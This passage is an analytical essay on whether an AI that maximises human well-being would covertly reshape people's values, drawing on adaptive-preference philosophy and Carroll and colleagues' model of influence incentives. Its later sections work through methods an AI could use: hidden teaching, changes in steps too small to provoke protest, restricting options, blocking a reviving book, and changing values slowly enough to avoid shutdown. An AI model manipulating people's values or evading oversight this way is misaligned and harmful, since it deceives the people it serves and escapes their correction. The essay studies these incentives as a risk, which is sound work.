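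The five unhappy years therefore count fully against the change. If the AI produced Miriam's new standards by managing what she saw, the forty contented years count for little or nothing. But the happiness she would have had with her firm and council seat would have counted. On this view, the AI should leave her alone, even though she will never complain.

This verdict depends on the AI's methods. If the AI had put its case openly, shown her the best replies and left her to decide, and she had still come to agree, her contentment would count. It is hard to say exactly where persuasion turns into indoctrination. Miriam's love of independence probably came from her parents, her school and the films she watched, so a test that disqualified every social influence would disqualify that too. Since other people certainly influenced her, the test has to be about how they did so.

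Sumner was partly responding to a debate about *adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting to what is available or imposed. Jon Elster took the title of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster objected to preferences that adjust this way without the person's awareness. He distinguished them from the preferences of someone who deliberately trains himself to want what he can have. If people's wants have adjusted to their options, whether those wants are satisfied is a poor guide to which options they should have had.

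The economist Amartya Sen argued that a measure based on pleasure or desire can make beggars, landless labourers and dominated housewives seem much better off than they are, because they learn to take pleasure in small mercies. He cited a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum wrote about an Indian woman who had put up with her husband's violence for years because she thought it was part of a woman's lot. Sen and Nussbaum both concluded that we should also ask what people are able to do and be.

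These examples show that contentment can be poor evidence of how well a life is going, but not that it always is when people have adapted. Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. A man who loses his sight and comes to prefer radio plays to films has adapted to his options, and an AI that disregarded his new preference would serve him badly. Bruckner also offers a way to tell worthy adaptive preferences from unworthy ones. But Miriam might well pass a test that asked only whether she endorses her preference on reflection, because the AI has also influenced the beliefs and values she would use to reflect.

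*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that some adaptive preferences involve an error in reasoning, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind their preferences. For example, Miriam has always wanted respect, by which she meant that people took her opinions seriously. If she now says that her husband respects her, and means that he provides for her, she is using the word for something other than what she wanted. An AI could look for changes of this kind, although people also change what they mean by a moral word when they come to understand it better.

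Dorsey (2017), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, takes no position on whether the standard examples are troubling, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because the preferences are adaptive. This seems right about Miriam. She had a firm and a seat on the council when the AI began, so she did not start by adjusting to a lack of options. Her case is troubling because the AI concealed what it was doing, and perhaps because the role is subordinate. An AI instructed to discount adaptive preferences might therefore override the blind man's love of radio plays and still count Miriam's contentment in full.

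It is also possible that the role is bad for Miriam at thirty-five but good for her at sixty. By then she might hate running a firm, so pushing her back into her old life could make her miserable. An AI that accepted both judgements would have a reason not to start the change, but not necessarily a reason to undo it.

### Goods that people need not want

On objective-list theory, neither Miriam's rejection nor her contentment settles whether her new life is good for her. Parfit suggests that the bad things might include being manipulated, being deceived and losing one's liberty or dignity, and that the good things might include knowledge, rational activity and developing one's abilities. Miriam's new life does badly on nearly all of these. The AI has manipulated her, she no longer runs her own affairs, and she no longer uses her skills as a plumber and a councillor.

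The AI also needs to know how much each item on the list matters, so two people could agree on every item and still build AIs that treat Miriam in opposite ways. Suppose enjoyment is on the list and the change brings Miriam the same 25 units as on hedonism. If losing control over her affairs takes away 1 unit in each of the forty-five years, she ends up 20 units worse off and the AI leaves her alone. If it takes away only half a unit a year, or 22.5 in total, she ends up 2.5 units better off and the AI goes ahead.

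The choice of items on the list matters too. If the list included knowledge but not liberty, the AI might force people to study for their own good. Moral goodness, which Parfit mentions, is an especially awkward item. An AI meant to make people morally good would need a view about whether wives ought to obey their husbands, and the makers who wrote the list would have decided Miriam's case in advance.

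The verdicts below apply to Miriam's case, where the persuasion is hidden and the contentment lasts. If a preacher did the persuading, the AI would compare the same two lives but also have to count the harm of interfering with the preacher.

| Theory of well-being | Does not wanting the role make it bad for her? | Does her later contentment count? | Does the AI avoid the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
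| Hedonism | Only through distress | Yes, in full | No |
| Desires as they occur | Yes, while she has the desire | Yes, through the new desires it satisfies | Only if lasting desires, such as the desire not to be manipulated, outweigh the new ones |
| Informed desires | Yes, if she would still reject it when informed | Only if it would survive the facts | Very likely, if her informed wishes at thirty-five decide; otherwise uncertain |
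| Sumner's authentic happiness | Only if it makes her unhappy with her life | Little or not at all, because the AI managed her standards | Yes |
| Objective list | Not by itself | Only as one item among others | Yes, if liberty and dignity carry enough weight |

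## Could the AI gain more by changing people until they no longer object?

A hedonistic AI would persuade Miriam because forty contented years outweigh five bad ones. The main counterargument to the 2012 participant's guess generalises from cases like hers. Critics can grant that people's rejection of a moral change lowers their well-being. But people reject a change because of their current values, which an AI that advises and teaches them can alter. The AI can therefore avoid this loss either by leaving people's morals alone or by bringing the change about and making sure they stop rejecting it. Distress during the change eventually ends. If the new values make people easier to satisfy, the gain lasts for the rest of their lives, so an AI that looks far enough ahead does better by changing them.

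Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, warned that an intelligent machine might deliberately modify people's preferences to make them "easier to satisfy". His example is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which companies typically design to get as many clicks as possible. Such an algorithm could learn what each user likes, but it could also change users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell thinks that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm could make users more extreme even if no programmer wanted that.

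Russell also partly blames these algorithms for a resurgence of fascism, which is a much larger claim. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, later wrote that many questions remain open about whether current recommender systems discover harmful long-term strategies. Russell's warning still holds as a claim about which strategy would score best.

### A model in which values can change

Carroll and colleagues stated this point mathematically. Researchers usually describe an AI's choices with a Markov decision process. At each step the AI takes an action, the world changes in response, and a fixed reward function scores the result. The AI looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too, because the person whose judgement it represents can change. Their model, called a dynamic-reward Markov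 decision process, has five parts. Their simplest example of it is about a man called Bob.

| Part | Symbol | In Bob's case |
|---|---|---|
| The states the world can be in | S | Only one, so nothing changes except Bob |
| The cognitive states the person can be in | Θ | Bob as he naturally is, and Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
| The actions open to the AI | A | Expose Bob to conspiracy theories, or do nothing |
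| The chance of each next world state s′ and cognitive state θ′, given the present ones and the action | T(s′, θ′ given s, θ, a) | Exposure makes Bob a conspiracy theorist; doing nothing returns him to his natural state |
| The person's scores, with a separate reward function for each cognitive state | R_θ(s, a, s′) | How Bob, in either state, rates exposure and inaction |

A cognitive state θ covers everything in a person that affects how they rate what the AI does, including their values, beliefs and emotions. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in state θ would give to action a when it takes the world from s to s′. The person need not be in state θ when the action happens. For example, Bob can say today what he thinks of being a contented conspiracy theorist next year.

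These five parts do not settle which Bob's scores should count. Under a *real-time objective*, the AI scores each moment by the values the person holds at that moment. If θₜ is the person's cognitive state at step t and the AI looks H steps ahead, it maximises the expected value of

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

until it has added H terms. This appeals to anyone who thinks that each moment should count by what it is like for the person living through it. It closely resembles the desire theory that counts desires as they occur. If the scores measured pleasure and pain, it would be hedonism.

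### Why Bob's objection counts only once

Bob starts with a low opinion of conspiracy theories. He scores each step at +10 if the AI does nothing and at −100 if it exposes him to one. A single exposure converts him. From then on, he scores each exposure at +100 and would score a step without one at −100.

| Steps the AI looks ahead | Total if it leaves Bob alone | Total if it keeps influencing him |
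|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The AI earns 10H by leaving Bob alone and 100(H − 1) − 100 by influencing him, where H is the horizon in steps. It therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever the horizon is longer than two steps. Bob's objection subtracts 100 from the AI's total, but he objects only to the first exposure, because by the next step he has become someone who likes what the AI is doing.

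Becoming a conspiracy theorist is largely a change of belief and not strictly a moral change, but the sums would be the same if the AI had exposed Bob to the doctrine that nobody owes anything to foreigners.

A defender of the real-time objective could say that if the numbers are right, converting Bob is best for him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes we can add scores over time and compare the scores of two very different Bobs on one scale, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. Another objection is that the example understates how much the original Bob minds. If he hates the prospect of decades as a conspiracy theorist, his first score should be far lower than −100, and should get lower as the horizon gets longer. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to make sure the conversion went ahead, and the two could keep adjusting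 their scores in response to each other forever.

The 2012 set-up avoids the bidding war because the AI measures how well Bob's life goes instead of collecting his votes. But this makes Bob's position worse, because a vote would let him object to his whole future at once. If the AI only measures how he is doing at each moment, his horror at that future counts only as much as it harms him while he still feels it.

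Carroll and colleagues also describe an example with the same structure and numbers in which many people would side with the AI. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch when an AI trainer nudges her to exercise. She hates the nudge, but once she has more energy she is glad of it and wants more nudges. An AI whose objective depends only on the numbers has to treat Diana and Bob alike, although someone might reasonably want it to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. We can therefore use the calculation to predict what the AI will do, but not to tell whether it has corrupted a person or helped them.

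### When influence is bound to pay

Carroll and colleagues judge whether an AI has influenced someone by comparing how the person's values develop with an *inaction baseline*, which is how they would have developed had the AI done nothing. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that best achieves it makes the person's values develop differently from that baseline. This definition includes side effects, so the AI need not be trying to change anyone.

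Their Theorem 1 gives conditions under which a real-time objective is certain to create such an incentive. The theorem is about a finite model with no element of chance, in which the person has only two possible cognitive states, the original one and a changed one. The AI can reach a situation in which a particular action changes the person. Nothing else can change them, and they cannot change back. Finally, the AI must be able to earn a higher long-run average score per step from the changed person than it could ever earn from the unchanged one:

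(long-run average after the change) − (best long-run average without it) > ε

where ε is a margin. If all this is true, every best policy changes the person once the horizon is long enough.

The AI loses a finite amount of well-being, C, once in reaching the changed state. Afterwards it gains g more per step than it otherwise would, so it makes up the loss after C/g steps and is ahead from then on. If H is large enough, the later gains outweigh the loss, however much people hate the change at first.

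Bob does not meet the conditions, because he returns to his natural state when the AI stops. The AI still gains by influencing him, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

The theorem does not show that any real moral change would meet its conditions. In particular, somebody has to show that people with the new values would have higher well-being year after year. The participant's challenge to name a disastrous set of values raised the same difficulty. But the critics only had to think of examples, whereas an AI could compare a great many moralities and variations on them. People acquired their present values from religion, family, war and accident, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if no other morality the AI could spread made people even slightly easier to satisfy.

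The condition about the long-run average also matters because contentment can fade. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the AI scores 1 per step if it leaves the person alone. If it influences the person, it loses 10 in each of the first two steps, then scores 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence gives the higher total if the AI looks between 6 and 15 steps ahead. Over 6 steps, the AI totals 10 with influence and 6 without it, but over 16 steps it totals 15 with influence and 16 without it. So an AI with a very long horizon would avoid a conversion whose satisfactions wear out, though it would still have a reason to look for one whose satisfactions last.

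### Scoring the past by final values

An AI has even freer rein under a *final-values objective*, which scores every moment by the values the person holds at the end. If θ_H is the person's last cognitive state, the AI maximises the expected value of

R_θ_H(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ_H(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …

again over H steps. The idea has some appeal, because people often understand their lives better in hindsight. A man may be glad at fifty that his parents made him stay at school, and his opinion at fifty seems better informed than his opinion at fifteen.

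But the AI can influence what people think in hindsight. Under the real-time objective, it lost 100 points for Bob's first exposure. Under the final-values objective, the converted Bob scores that exposure too, and he likes it. Even if the AI looks only one step ahead, it scores +100 for influencing him and +10 for leaving him alone. His original opinion doesn't count. Even a brutal re-education would not lower the AI's score if the people put through it were grateful afterwards.

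The same thing can happen without brutality. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she eats badly without guilt. In the end she approves, though she might have been horrified before the assistant influenced her.

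This objective gives the AI a reason to avoid changes that people still regret at the end. It would not make the young trader ruthless if he would be ashamed of it at fifty and the AI could do nothing about his shame. But if the AI could persuade him at forty-nine that scruples don't matter, it would have a reason to do that instead of keeping him from becoming ruthless. Carroll and colleagues compare five objectives besides these two and the initial-values objective, which scores everything by the values a person started with.

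### A society taught to be content

Suppose an AI spreads the morality of contentment with one's station through a whole society, using schools, sermons and everyday advice. For four years people quarrel with their children, resent their employers and fear for the future, and each loses 5 units of well-being a year compared with life without the change. Then they accept the new morality, envy each other less and worry less about failure, and each gains 1 unit a year.

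Each person loses 20 units of well-being over the four years of distress, then gains one unit for each year of contentment. The gains equal this loss after twenty years of contentment, which is twenty-four years after the AI began. After fifty years, each person has gained 46 units, for a net gain of 26. The total is positive because the contentment lasts much longer than the distress, although the yearly gain is only a fifth of the yearly loss.

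These figures are invented, and changing them can reverse the result.

| What is different | How far ahead the AI looks | Total per person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 years | +26 |
| Distress costs 15 units a year for the four years | 50 years | −14 |
| Everyone regrets the change and loses 1 unit a year after the first four years | 50 years | −66 |
| One person in eight never accepts the change and keeps losing 5 units a year | 50 years | −8.5 |
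| The AI has a short horizon | 15 years | −9 |

The case of the unreconciled minority seems the most realistic, since persecuted churches and banned political parties have often kept their convictions for generations. With these figures, a minority of about one in eleven cancels the gain over fifty years. If the minority is as large as one in six and never shrinks, the AI never makes up the loss, however long the period. The participant's guess is therefore most likely to be right about moral changes that some people would hate for the rest of their lives, even if most of their neighbours came to accept them.

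An AI that gives less weight to later years is also more cautious. If it values each year 5 per cent less than the year before, the contentment never makes up for the distress, even if the contentment lasts forever. At 4 per cent, it takes 54 years of contentment to make up for the distress. Theorem 1 does not contradict this, because it adds up scores without discounting later ones.

But the AI can try to remove these obstacles. It can look for a gentler transition if one is too painful, and if a minority will not accept the change, it can try to change those people so that they do.

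### Ways to avoid the rejection

A good model of human well-being would help the AI predict which methods people would notice, resent or forgive. But it could not count on people volunteering to have their values changed. Russell asks why someone who prefers A to B would ever undergo an experience that she knew would make her prefer B, since she would then choose something she does not want now. So the AI would have to rely on influence that people do not foresee, or do not recognise as changing their values.

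The obvious way for the AI to change people without provoking objections is to hide what it is doing. Suppose that openly teaching the morality of contentment causes distress that lowers each person's well-being by 20 units. Teaching it covertly, through the choice of stories and examples, causes no loss unless people find out, in which case their anger lowers each person's well-being by 60. If the chance of discovery is below one in three, the expected loss is smaller when the AI hides the teaching. This reasoning works best on hedonism. On theories that count undiscovered manipulation as a harm, hidden teaching lowers well-being even if nobody finds out.

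The AI could also change people in steps too small to provoke a protest. Suppose the distress a step causes is the square of its size. A change of size 10 made all at once causes 100 units of distress. Ten steps of size 1 cause 10 units in total, and a hundred steps of size 0.1 cause only 1. This assumes that large steps upset people out of proportion to their size, and that people judge each step by the values they hold at that point. If distress were proportional to the size of the step, dividing the change up would not reduce the total. Someone who still held the original values, such as a grandparent, would see how much had changed and could tell the others.

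Adults' values drift this way even without AI. Russell attributes the drift to the media, government, friends, employers and people's own experience. He suggests that many supporters of the Third Reich may not have started out as genocidal sadists. The outrage abroad that the participant pointed to did little to stop the drift among supporters at home.

An AI could also change what people enjoy without persuading them, by limiting what they can do. Carroll and colleagues imagine an AI partner in *Overcooked*, a video game in which players make soup together. The human player likes delivering finished soups and has no interest in carrying onions, but she comes to enjoy whatever she does. Each soup takes three onions and one delivery, so a player who likes carrying onions has more to enjoy than one who likes delivering soups. An AI with a real-time objective therefore has a reason to stand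 in front of the plates until she gives up and carries an onion. Her first onion moves her halfway to caring only about onions, and her second moves her half the remaining distance.

The AI has not argued with her or lied to her. An AI careers adviser could similarly teach people to be content with their position by never mentioning a job above it. Those people would have adaptive preferences in the ordinary sense, and the AI would have created the lack of options that produced those preferences.

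Once people have changed, the AI has a reason to discourage them from changing back. Suppose that ten years after it began to spread the morality of contentment, a popular book could revive ambition. The revival would bring another four years of quarrels at 5 units a year, after which people would be exactly as well off as if the AI had never interfered. Each person's total over fifty years would be −34 units instead of +26, so the AI would gain 60 units per person by keeping the book from catching on. It might do this by recommending other books, or by reassuring readers who start to wonder what they could have become. By this time people would object to the revival as a harmful moral change. Their distress at losing their new values would give the AI the same kind of reason to protect those values as it once had to protect the old ones.

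The AI could also wait for a generation that has never held the old values. Russell suggests that children may constantly infer their parents' and peers' preferences from how those people behave, and then adopt them. If so, an AI could influence children without teaching them directly, by changing how the people around them behave. Children brought up this way would have no prior judgement to overcome. Their parents and grandparents, who would still remember the alternative, would be the ones distressed.

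The older generations' outrage would deter the AI, as the participant expected, only if the AI counted few enough later generations. Suppose each adult now alive loses 3 units of well-being a year for another thirty years, or 90 units. Each member of a later generation of the same size gains 1 unit a year for eighty years, or 80 units. If the AI counts one later generation, the total is −10 for each adult now alive, so it doesn't change people's values. If it counts two, the total is +70, so it does. Outraged adults could still stop the AI by switching it off, but they might not see much to be outraged about. Older people have always complained that the young have the wrong values, so if the AI changed those values slowly, the change could easily pass for an ordinary difference between generations.

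### Creating people who are easier to satisfy

An AI could avoid the difficulty of changing people by adding new ones who are easy to make happy. One critic in the 2012 discussion would have counted this as an improvement. The participant's reply relied on living people's distress and the threat of shutdown.

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) describes a case that tests this reply. Technology might one day create "super-beneficiaries", beings who turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. The resources needed to make a hundred humans happy might instead make a million of these beings ten times happier. If a happy human counts as 1 unit of well-being, that is 10 million units instead of 100.

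Suppose the AI creates the first million newcomers, and each of the eight billion living humans loses one-hundredth of a unit on hearing the news. Together they lose 80 million units, eight times what the newcomers gain, so the participant's reply works. But people's distress would not grow in proportion to the number of newcomers, and nobody can lose more than they have. With the resources of 80,000 humans, the AI could produce eight billion units, as much as all of humanity would have if everyone were happy. Beyond that, creating more newcomers would raise total well-being even if every living human lost everything. The participant conceded that the reply might fail if the AI could suddenly create an enormous number of people.

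The reply fails completely if the newcomers replace the people who object. Barrington warns that systems trained to optimise well-being might rate such a replacement as a substantial improvement, and argues that a small number of engineers have no right to create technology that would do this. Limiting the objective to *human* well-being offers some protection, since super-beneficiaries might not be human, but it doesn't stop the AI from creating humans who are unusually easy to please.

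If the AI counts only the well-being of people who already exist, the participant's reply is hardly needed, because newcomers' happiness adds nothing to the total. If it counts everyone who will ever live, the reply holds only while there are too few newcomers for their happiness to outweigh the distress of the living, or while the living can discover the plan and stop it.

An AI limited to human methods would have to rely on ordinary births to create new people. That would slow it down, which helps the participant, but it would also give people much less to object to. Some communities raise their children to want little and be cheerful about it. The AI could advise their members on how to afford larger families and help them find spouses who share their outlook. The parents would want these children, and their neighbours would probably not see the births as part of a plan to make humanity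 easier to satisfy.

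## What if the moral change costs humans no well-being?

Almost all the harms considered so far fall on humans whose well-being the AI counts. But morality also protects animals, which a total of human well-being excludes, and newborn babies, who may count for very little. If people stop caring about animals or newborns, the AI counts what those people gain and lose but may leave out the harm to the victims. The argument that the AI would resist the moral change is weakest here, because it depends almost entirely on the distress of onlookers.

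Three of the changes that a critic suggested in the 2012 discussion help test this: acceptance of cruelty to animals, acceptance of infanticide and a return to the gender roles of the 1950s. For each, we can ask who loses, whether the AI counts them, and whether the loss continues after the change.

### Cruelty to animals

In the Middle Ages people set cats on fire for entertainment, and crowds watched dogs attack chained bears. In a modern version of this morality, people might come to see farm animals as machines for making meat and repeal the laws that give the animals room to move. The animals would suffer for as long as they were kept this way.

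Suppose the change upsets people for three years, and each person loses 2 units of well-being a year. After that they no longer mind, and each gains 0.2 units a year from cheaper food. Over fifty years each person loses 6 units and gains 9.4, a net gain of 3.4, so an AI that counts only human well-being would go ahead with the change. If it also counted the animals' suffering, and that came to 1 unit a year for every human, the total would be −46.6 per person and the AI would decline.

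The AI favours the change in this example because concern for animals lowers human well-being. If the concern didn't lower well-being, the AI would have no reason to end it, but it would also have little reason to stop an advertiser from gradually weakening it.

Immanuel Kant thought that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people. If he was right, even an AI that counts only human well-being has a reason to discourage cruelty to animals. But his claim is more plausible for people who watch bear-baiting than for shoppers who buy bacon and never see a pig. The participant conceded that people's views about killing animals might be easier to manipulate than their other values.

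### Infanticide

Parents in ancient Greece and Rome sometimes left unwanted newborns outdoors to die. A newborn is human, so the AI counts its well-being. If the child would have gained 2 units of well-being a year for seventy years, its death takes 140 units off the total. But suppose the parents can afford only one child, and after the death they have another who gains 3 units a year for just as long. The total is then 70 units higher than if the first child had lived, so a pure maximiser would choose the replacement.

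On some desire theories, a newborn's death is a small loss even without a replacement. The philosopher Michael Tooley argued in 1972 that newborns have no serious right to life, partly because they cannot yet want to go on living. An AI that counted only the desires people actually have could reason similarly. An AI that also counted the desires the child would have developed would find a much larger loss.

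The later judgement also has a weakness in the case of infanticide, because the victims never grow up to condemn the practice and only survivors judge it afterwards.

### The gender roles of the 1950s

Women's well-being does count in the total, and the participant argued that the AI would avoid these roles because women disliked them. But that reason holds only while women dislike the roles, and they might come to accept them, as Miriam did.

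The AI also subtracts women's losses from men's gains. If each woman lost 1 unit of well-being a year and each man gained 2, the total would rise even if women never stopped objecting.

| Moral change | Who loses most | Does an AI that counts only humans count them? | How long does the loss last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of cruelty to animals | Animals | No | As long as the cruelty does, although people's distress may end much sooner |
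| Acceptance of infanticide | Newborns | Yes, but theories of well-being disagree about how much a newborn loses | Each death is permanent, and the victims cannot complain |
| Return to 1950s gender roles | Women | Yes | On hedonism, as long as the roles make women less happy; on an objective list, as long as women lack liberty |

### Sympathy and commitment

The participant's guess relied on people hating a moral change, but people can think a change is terrible without feeling much about it. Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) distinguishes sympathy from commitment in this way. You have sympathy for a prisoner if knowing that he is being tortured makes you ill, and a commitment if you feel no worse but think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

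Sympathy makes your well-being depend on the prisoner's. Sen therefore considers action based on sympathy egoistic in one sense, since helping the prisoner also relieves your own distress. But someone who acts on a commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for himself.

An AI that measures well-being by people's feelings would take account of sympathy but not of commitment. Consider a man who loves bacon and has no particular feelings for pigs, but has given up meat because he thinks killing them is unjust. His commitment deprives him of a pleasure every week. If the AI persuaded him that pigs don't matter, he would enjoy his breakfast more and feel no guilt about it. The AI therefore has a reason to talk him out of his principles, and that reason is stronger the more he gives up for them.

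Some people find that living by a principle makes their lives more satisfying. The AI would have to count that satisfaction too, but it could look for another principle that satisfied them just as well and reduced human well-being less in other ways.

### Do moral wishes count towards well-being?

A desire theorist can reply that the man's wish for people to stop killing pigs is a desire like any other. If it counts towards his well-being, he is worse off when farms kill more pigs, whatever he feels about it. The AI would then have to take his commitment into account.

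Derek Parfit gave a reason to doubt that such wishes count. Suppose you meet a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and you strongly want her to recover. She recovers long after you have forgotten her. Her recovery does not seem to make *your* life go better. Parfit's Success Theory excludes this desire because it is not about your own life, and it would exclude most people's wishes about farm animals for the same reason.

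In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that counting such wishes is unfair. He distinguished personal preferences, about what a person will have or enjoy, from external preferences, about what other people should have. One of his examples is a choice between building a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose 40 people want to swim, 50 want to see plays, and 20 would do neither but want the pool because they admire athletes. The pool wins by 60 to 50 if every preference counts equally, but the theatre wins by 50 to 40 if only personal preferences count.

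Dworkin called this double counting, because the swimmers benefit from their admirers' preferences as well as their own. He was more worried about racists, who want black people to have less. A calculation that includes this wish does not treat black people as equals.

An AI that followed Dworkin would ignore men's wishes for women to stay at home, but it would also ignore people's wishes for animals to be safe. His objection about double counting doesn't fit the animals very well. The swimmers' own preferences already count once, but a pig's preferences don't count at all in a total that includes only humans, so counting someone's wish on the pig's behalf doesn't count the pig twice.

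The economist John Harsanyi wanted to exclude fewer preferences. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he left out antisocial ones such as sadism, envy and malice. He thought utilitarians care about people's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person does not oblige anyone to help him hurt another. If we extend this to animal victims, the AI would count people's wish to protect bears and ignore people's pleasure in watching dogs attack them.

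But Harsanyi's rule does little about preferences that come from indifference rather than malice. A shopper can buy bacon without malice towards pigs, and a husband can sincerely believe that women are happier at home without malice towards women. The AI could count both preferences in full and still help to narrow people's moral concern.

Even if the AI counts people's desires for animals to be treated well, animals are safe only while people care about them. Suppose a woman loses 1 unit of well-being a year because she wants farms to treat pigs better and they do not. The AI could improve the farms, but food would become more expensive, which would reduce her well-being by 0.8 units a year, or 40 units over fifty years. Or it could persuade her to stop caring, which would cause her 5 units of distress once. Persuading her would leave her with more well-being, unless it also frustrated other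 desires, such as the desire not to be manipulated, and so reduced her well-being by more than improving the farms would.

### Counting every sentient being

The obvious remedy is to count the well-being of every being that can feel. Cruelty to animals would then lower the total directly, even if no human minded it. But the AI would need to know how much each animal's well-being matters compared with a human's. A participant in *Is friendly AI trivial if the AI cannot rewire human values* suggested in passing that a bug has lower well-being than a human, but did not say how much lower.

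The exact weight given to each animal matters because there are so many small animals. If a shrimp counts for a thousandth of a human, a trillion shrimp count for as much as a billion people, but at a millionth they count for only as much as a million. So people who agree that shrimp matter, but disagree about how much, could build AIs that behave very differently.

The wider objective also gives the AI a reason to promote moral changes that most people would reject. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemical commentary on utilitarians in AI companies, gives the example of the physician Paul Farmer, who saw his greater love for his own daughter as a lack of empathy towards other children. An AI that counted all humans equally might already have a reason to teach parents to think like Farmer, if other children needed the parents' money and attention more. If it counted animals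 too, parents would have to weigh their children's interests against those of vastly more beings.

The conflict is more severe if AI systems can feel and are super-beneficiaries of the kind Barrington describes. A commentary in AI Frontiers describes a compromise discussed by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in which such beings receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans keep the rest. According to the commentary, utilitarians who had to choose between AIs and humans would almost certainly choose the AIs. That prediction is fair for a pure maximiser, but less so for people, who often hold other values. The argument also assumes that AI systems can have enormous well-being, which nobody has shown.

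The commentary recommends an alternative called Eigenism, which gives more weight to the well-being of those a person is more closely connected to. This would let parents favour their own children. But most people have no close connection to a pig in a shed, so an AI that followed Eigenism might again do little to protect it.

### Women's happiness since the 1970s

Women's well-being counts whether the AI considers only humans or every sentient being. A hedonistic AI's view of 1950s gender roles therefore depends partly on whether women have been happier without them. Most people now approve of women's greater freedom, and many would expect surveys to show that it made women happier.

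Stevenson and Wolfers (2009), in *The Paradox of Declining Female Happiness*, found, however, that American women became less happy between 1972 and 2006, both in absolute terms and relative to men. They used the General Social Survey, which asks a representative sample of Americans (about 1,500 a year at first and 4,500 in 2006) whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Women were 4 percentage points more likely than men to say they were very happy in 1972, and 1 point less likely by 2006. Measured against the 1972 distribution of men's happiness, the median woman fell from the 53rd percentile in 1972 to the 49th in 2006.

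Women's happiness fell relative to men's by about one-eighth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the differences between individuals. But Stevenson and Wolfers estimate that unemployment would have to rise by about 8½ percentage points to lower happiness by as much. In the European Union, happiness rose for both sexes, but more for men.

These figures do not show that equality made women unhappy. If the strain of combining a job with housework were to blame, happiness should have fallen more among working mothers than among mothers who stayed at home, but Stevenson and Wolfers found similar declines in both groups. Black women became happier. Stevenson and Wolfers suggest that women may have started to compare themselves with men, or that their expectations rose faster than society could meet them. Women's lives could have improved in many ways while their reported happiness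 fell.

The measurements are also open to doubt. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) points out that answers such as "very happy" and "pretty happy" have an order but no known distance between them, so researchers cannot compare average happiness without further assumptions. In the General Social Survey, women became less likely, relative to men, to choose the top answer and more likely to choose the bottom one. This makes the decline more convincing, but it doesn't show how happiness changed among people who gave the same answer.

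Men and women may also misreport their happiness in different ways. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) suggests that traditional gender roles put pressure on women to seem cheerful, which may explain why they often report being at least as happy as men despite lower pay and other disadvantages. If that pressure has weakened, women might now report less happiness without feeling any worse. This is only a possibility, since the paper's explanation covers the gap between the sexes, not how that gap changed.

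More recent research still finds a relative decline but disagrees about whether women or men are happier today. *Two paradoxes in women's well-being* (Kaiser, Muggleton and colleagues, 2025) concludes from a review that women's well-being has declined relative to men's over the past fifty years. It reports that women are more satisfied with their lives than men but have worse mental health and more negative feelings. *The Female Happiness Paradox* (Blanchflower and Bryson, 2024) finds that men have recently been both happier and more satisfied, even before the COVID-19 pandemic. It also shows that results for positive feelings depend on the months in which people are surveyed.

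An AI that relied on these surveys, and assumed that equality had caused the decline, might conclude that it should restore the social norms of the 1950s. The AI in the 2012 set-up is supposed to understand well-being well enough to avoid that mistake. But a hedonistic AI that correctly found that a moral change had made people less happy would have a reason to reverse it, even if most people thought the change was right.

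### Happiness and the acceptance of inequality

People who see an injustice may be less happy than people who see nothing wrong. In *Why Are Conservatives Happier Than Liberals?*, Napier and Jost (2008) tested this idea in three studies with nationally representative data from the United States and nine other countries. People on the political right reported greater well-being than people on the left, and their tendency to rationalise inequality statistically accounted for at least part of the difference.

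In one of the American studies, 1,142 people responded to six statements, including one that unequal chances in life are not a big problem. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*, people who agreed more strongly were happier (a regression coefficient of 0.23), even after Napier and Jost allowed for conservatism, income, church attendance and several other factors. But they measured attitudes and happiness in the same wave of interviews, after the 2000 election, so the result cannot show whether accepting inequality made people happier or being happy made inequality easier to accept.

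Napier and Jost also found that the gap in happiness between liberals and conservatives widened as American incomes became more unequal between 1974 and 2004. According to Good Authority's *Why is this man glowering when he should be smiling*, well-being fell as inequality grew, but only among liberals. If accepting inequality really protects people from distress, a hedonistic AI could raise well-being either by reducing inequality or by teaching people not to mind it. It would teach them not to mind if that raised well-being more.

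The same reasoning might apply to gender roles. *The Relationship Between Income Inequality and the Palliative Function of Meritocracy Belief* cites research in which people with hostile or benevolent sexist beliefs reported greater well-being. But it describes the benefit of justifying inequality as temporary, so an AI that maximised well-being over decades would have less reason to spread such beliefs.

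Later studies cast doubt on whether there is much to gain. FORRT's *Why Are Conservatives Happier Than Liberals?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat Napier and Jost's work, by Jetten and colleagues (2012). They did not find that justifying the social system explained the link between conservatism and life satisfaction.

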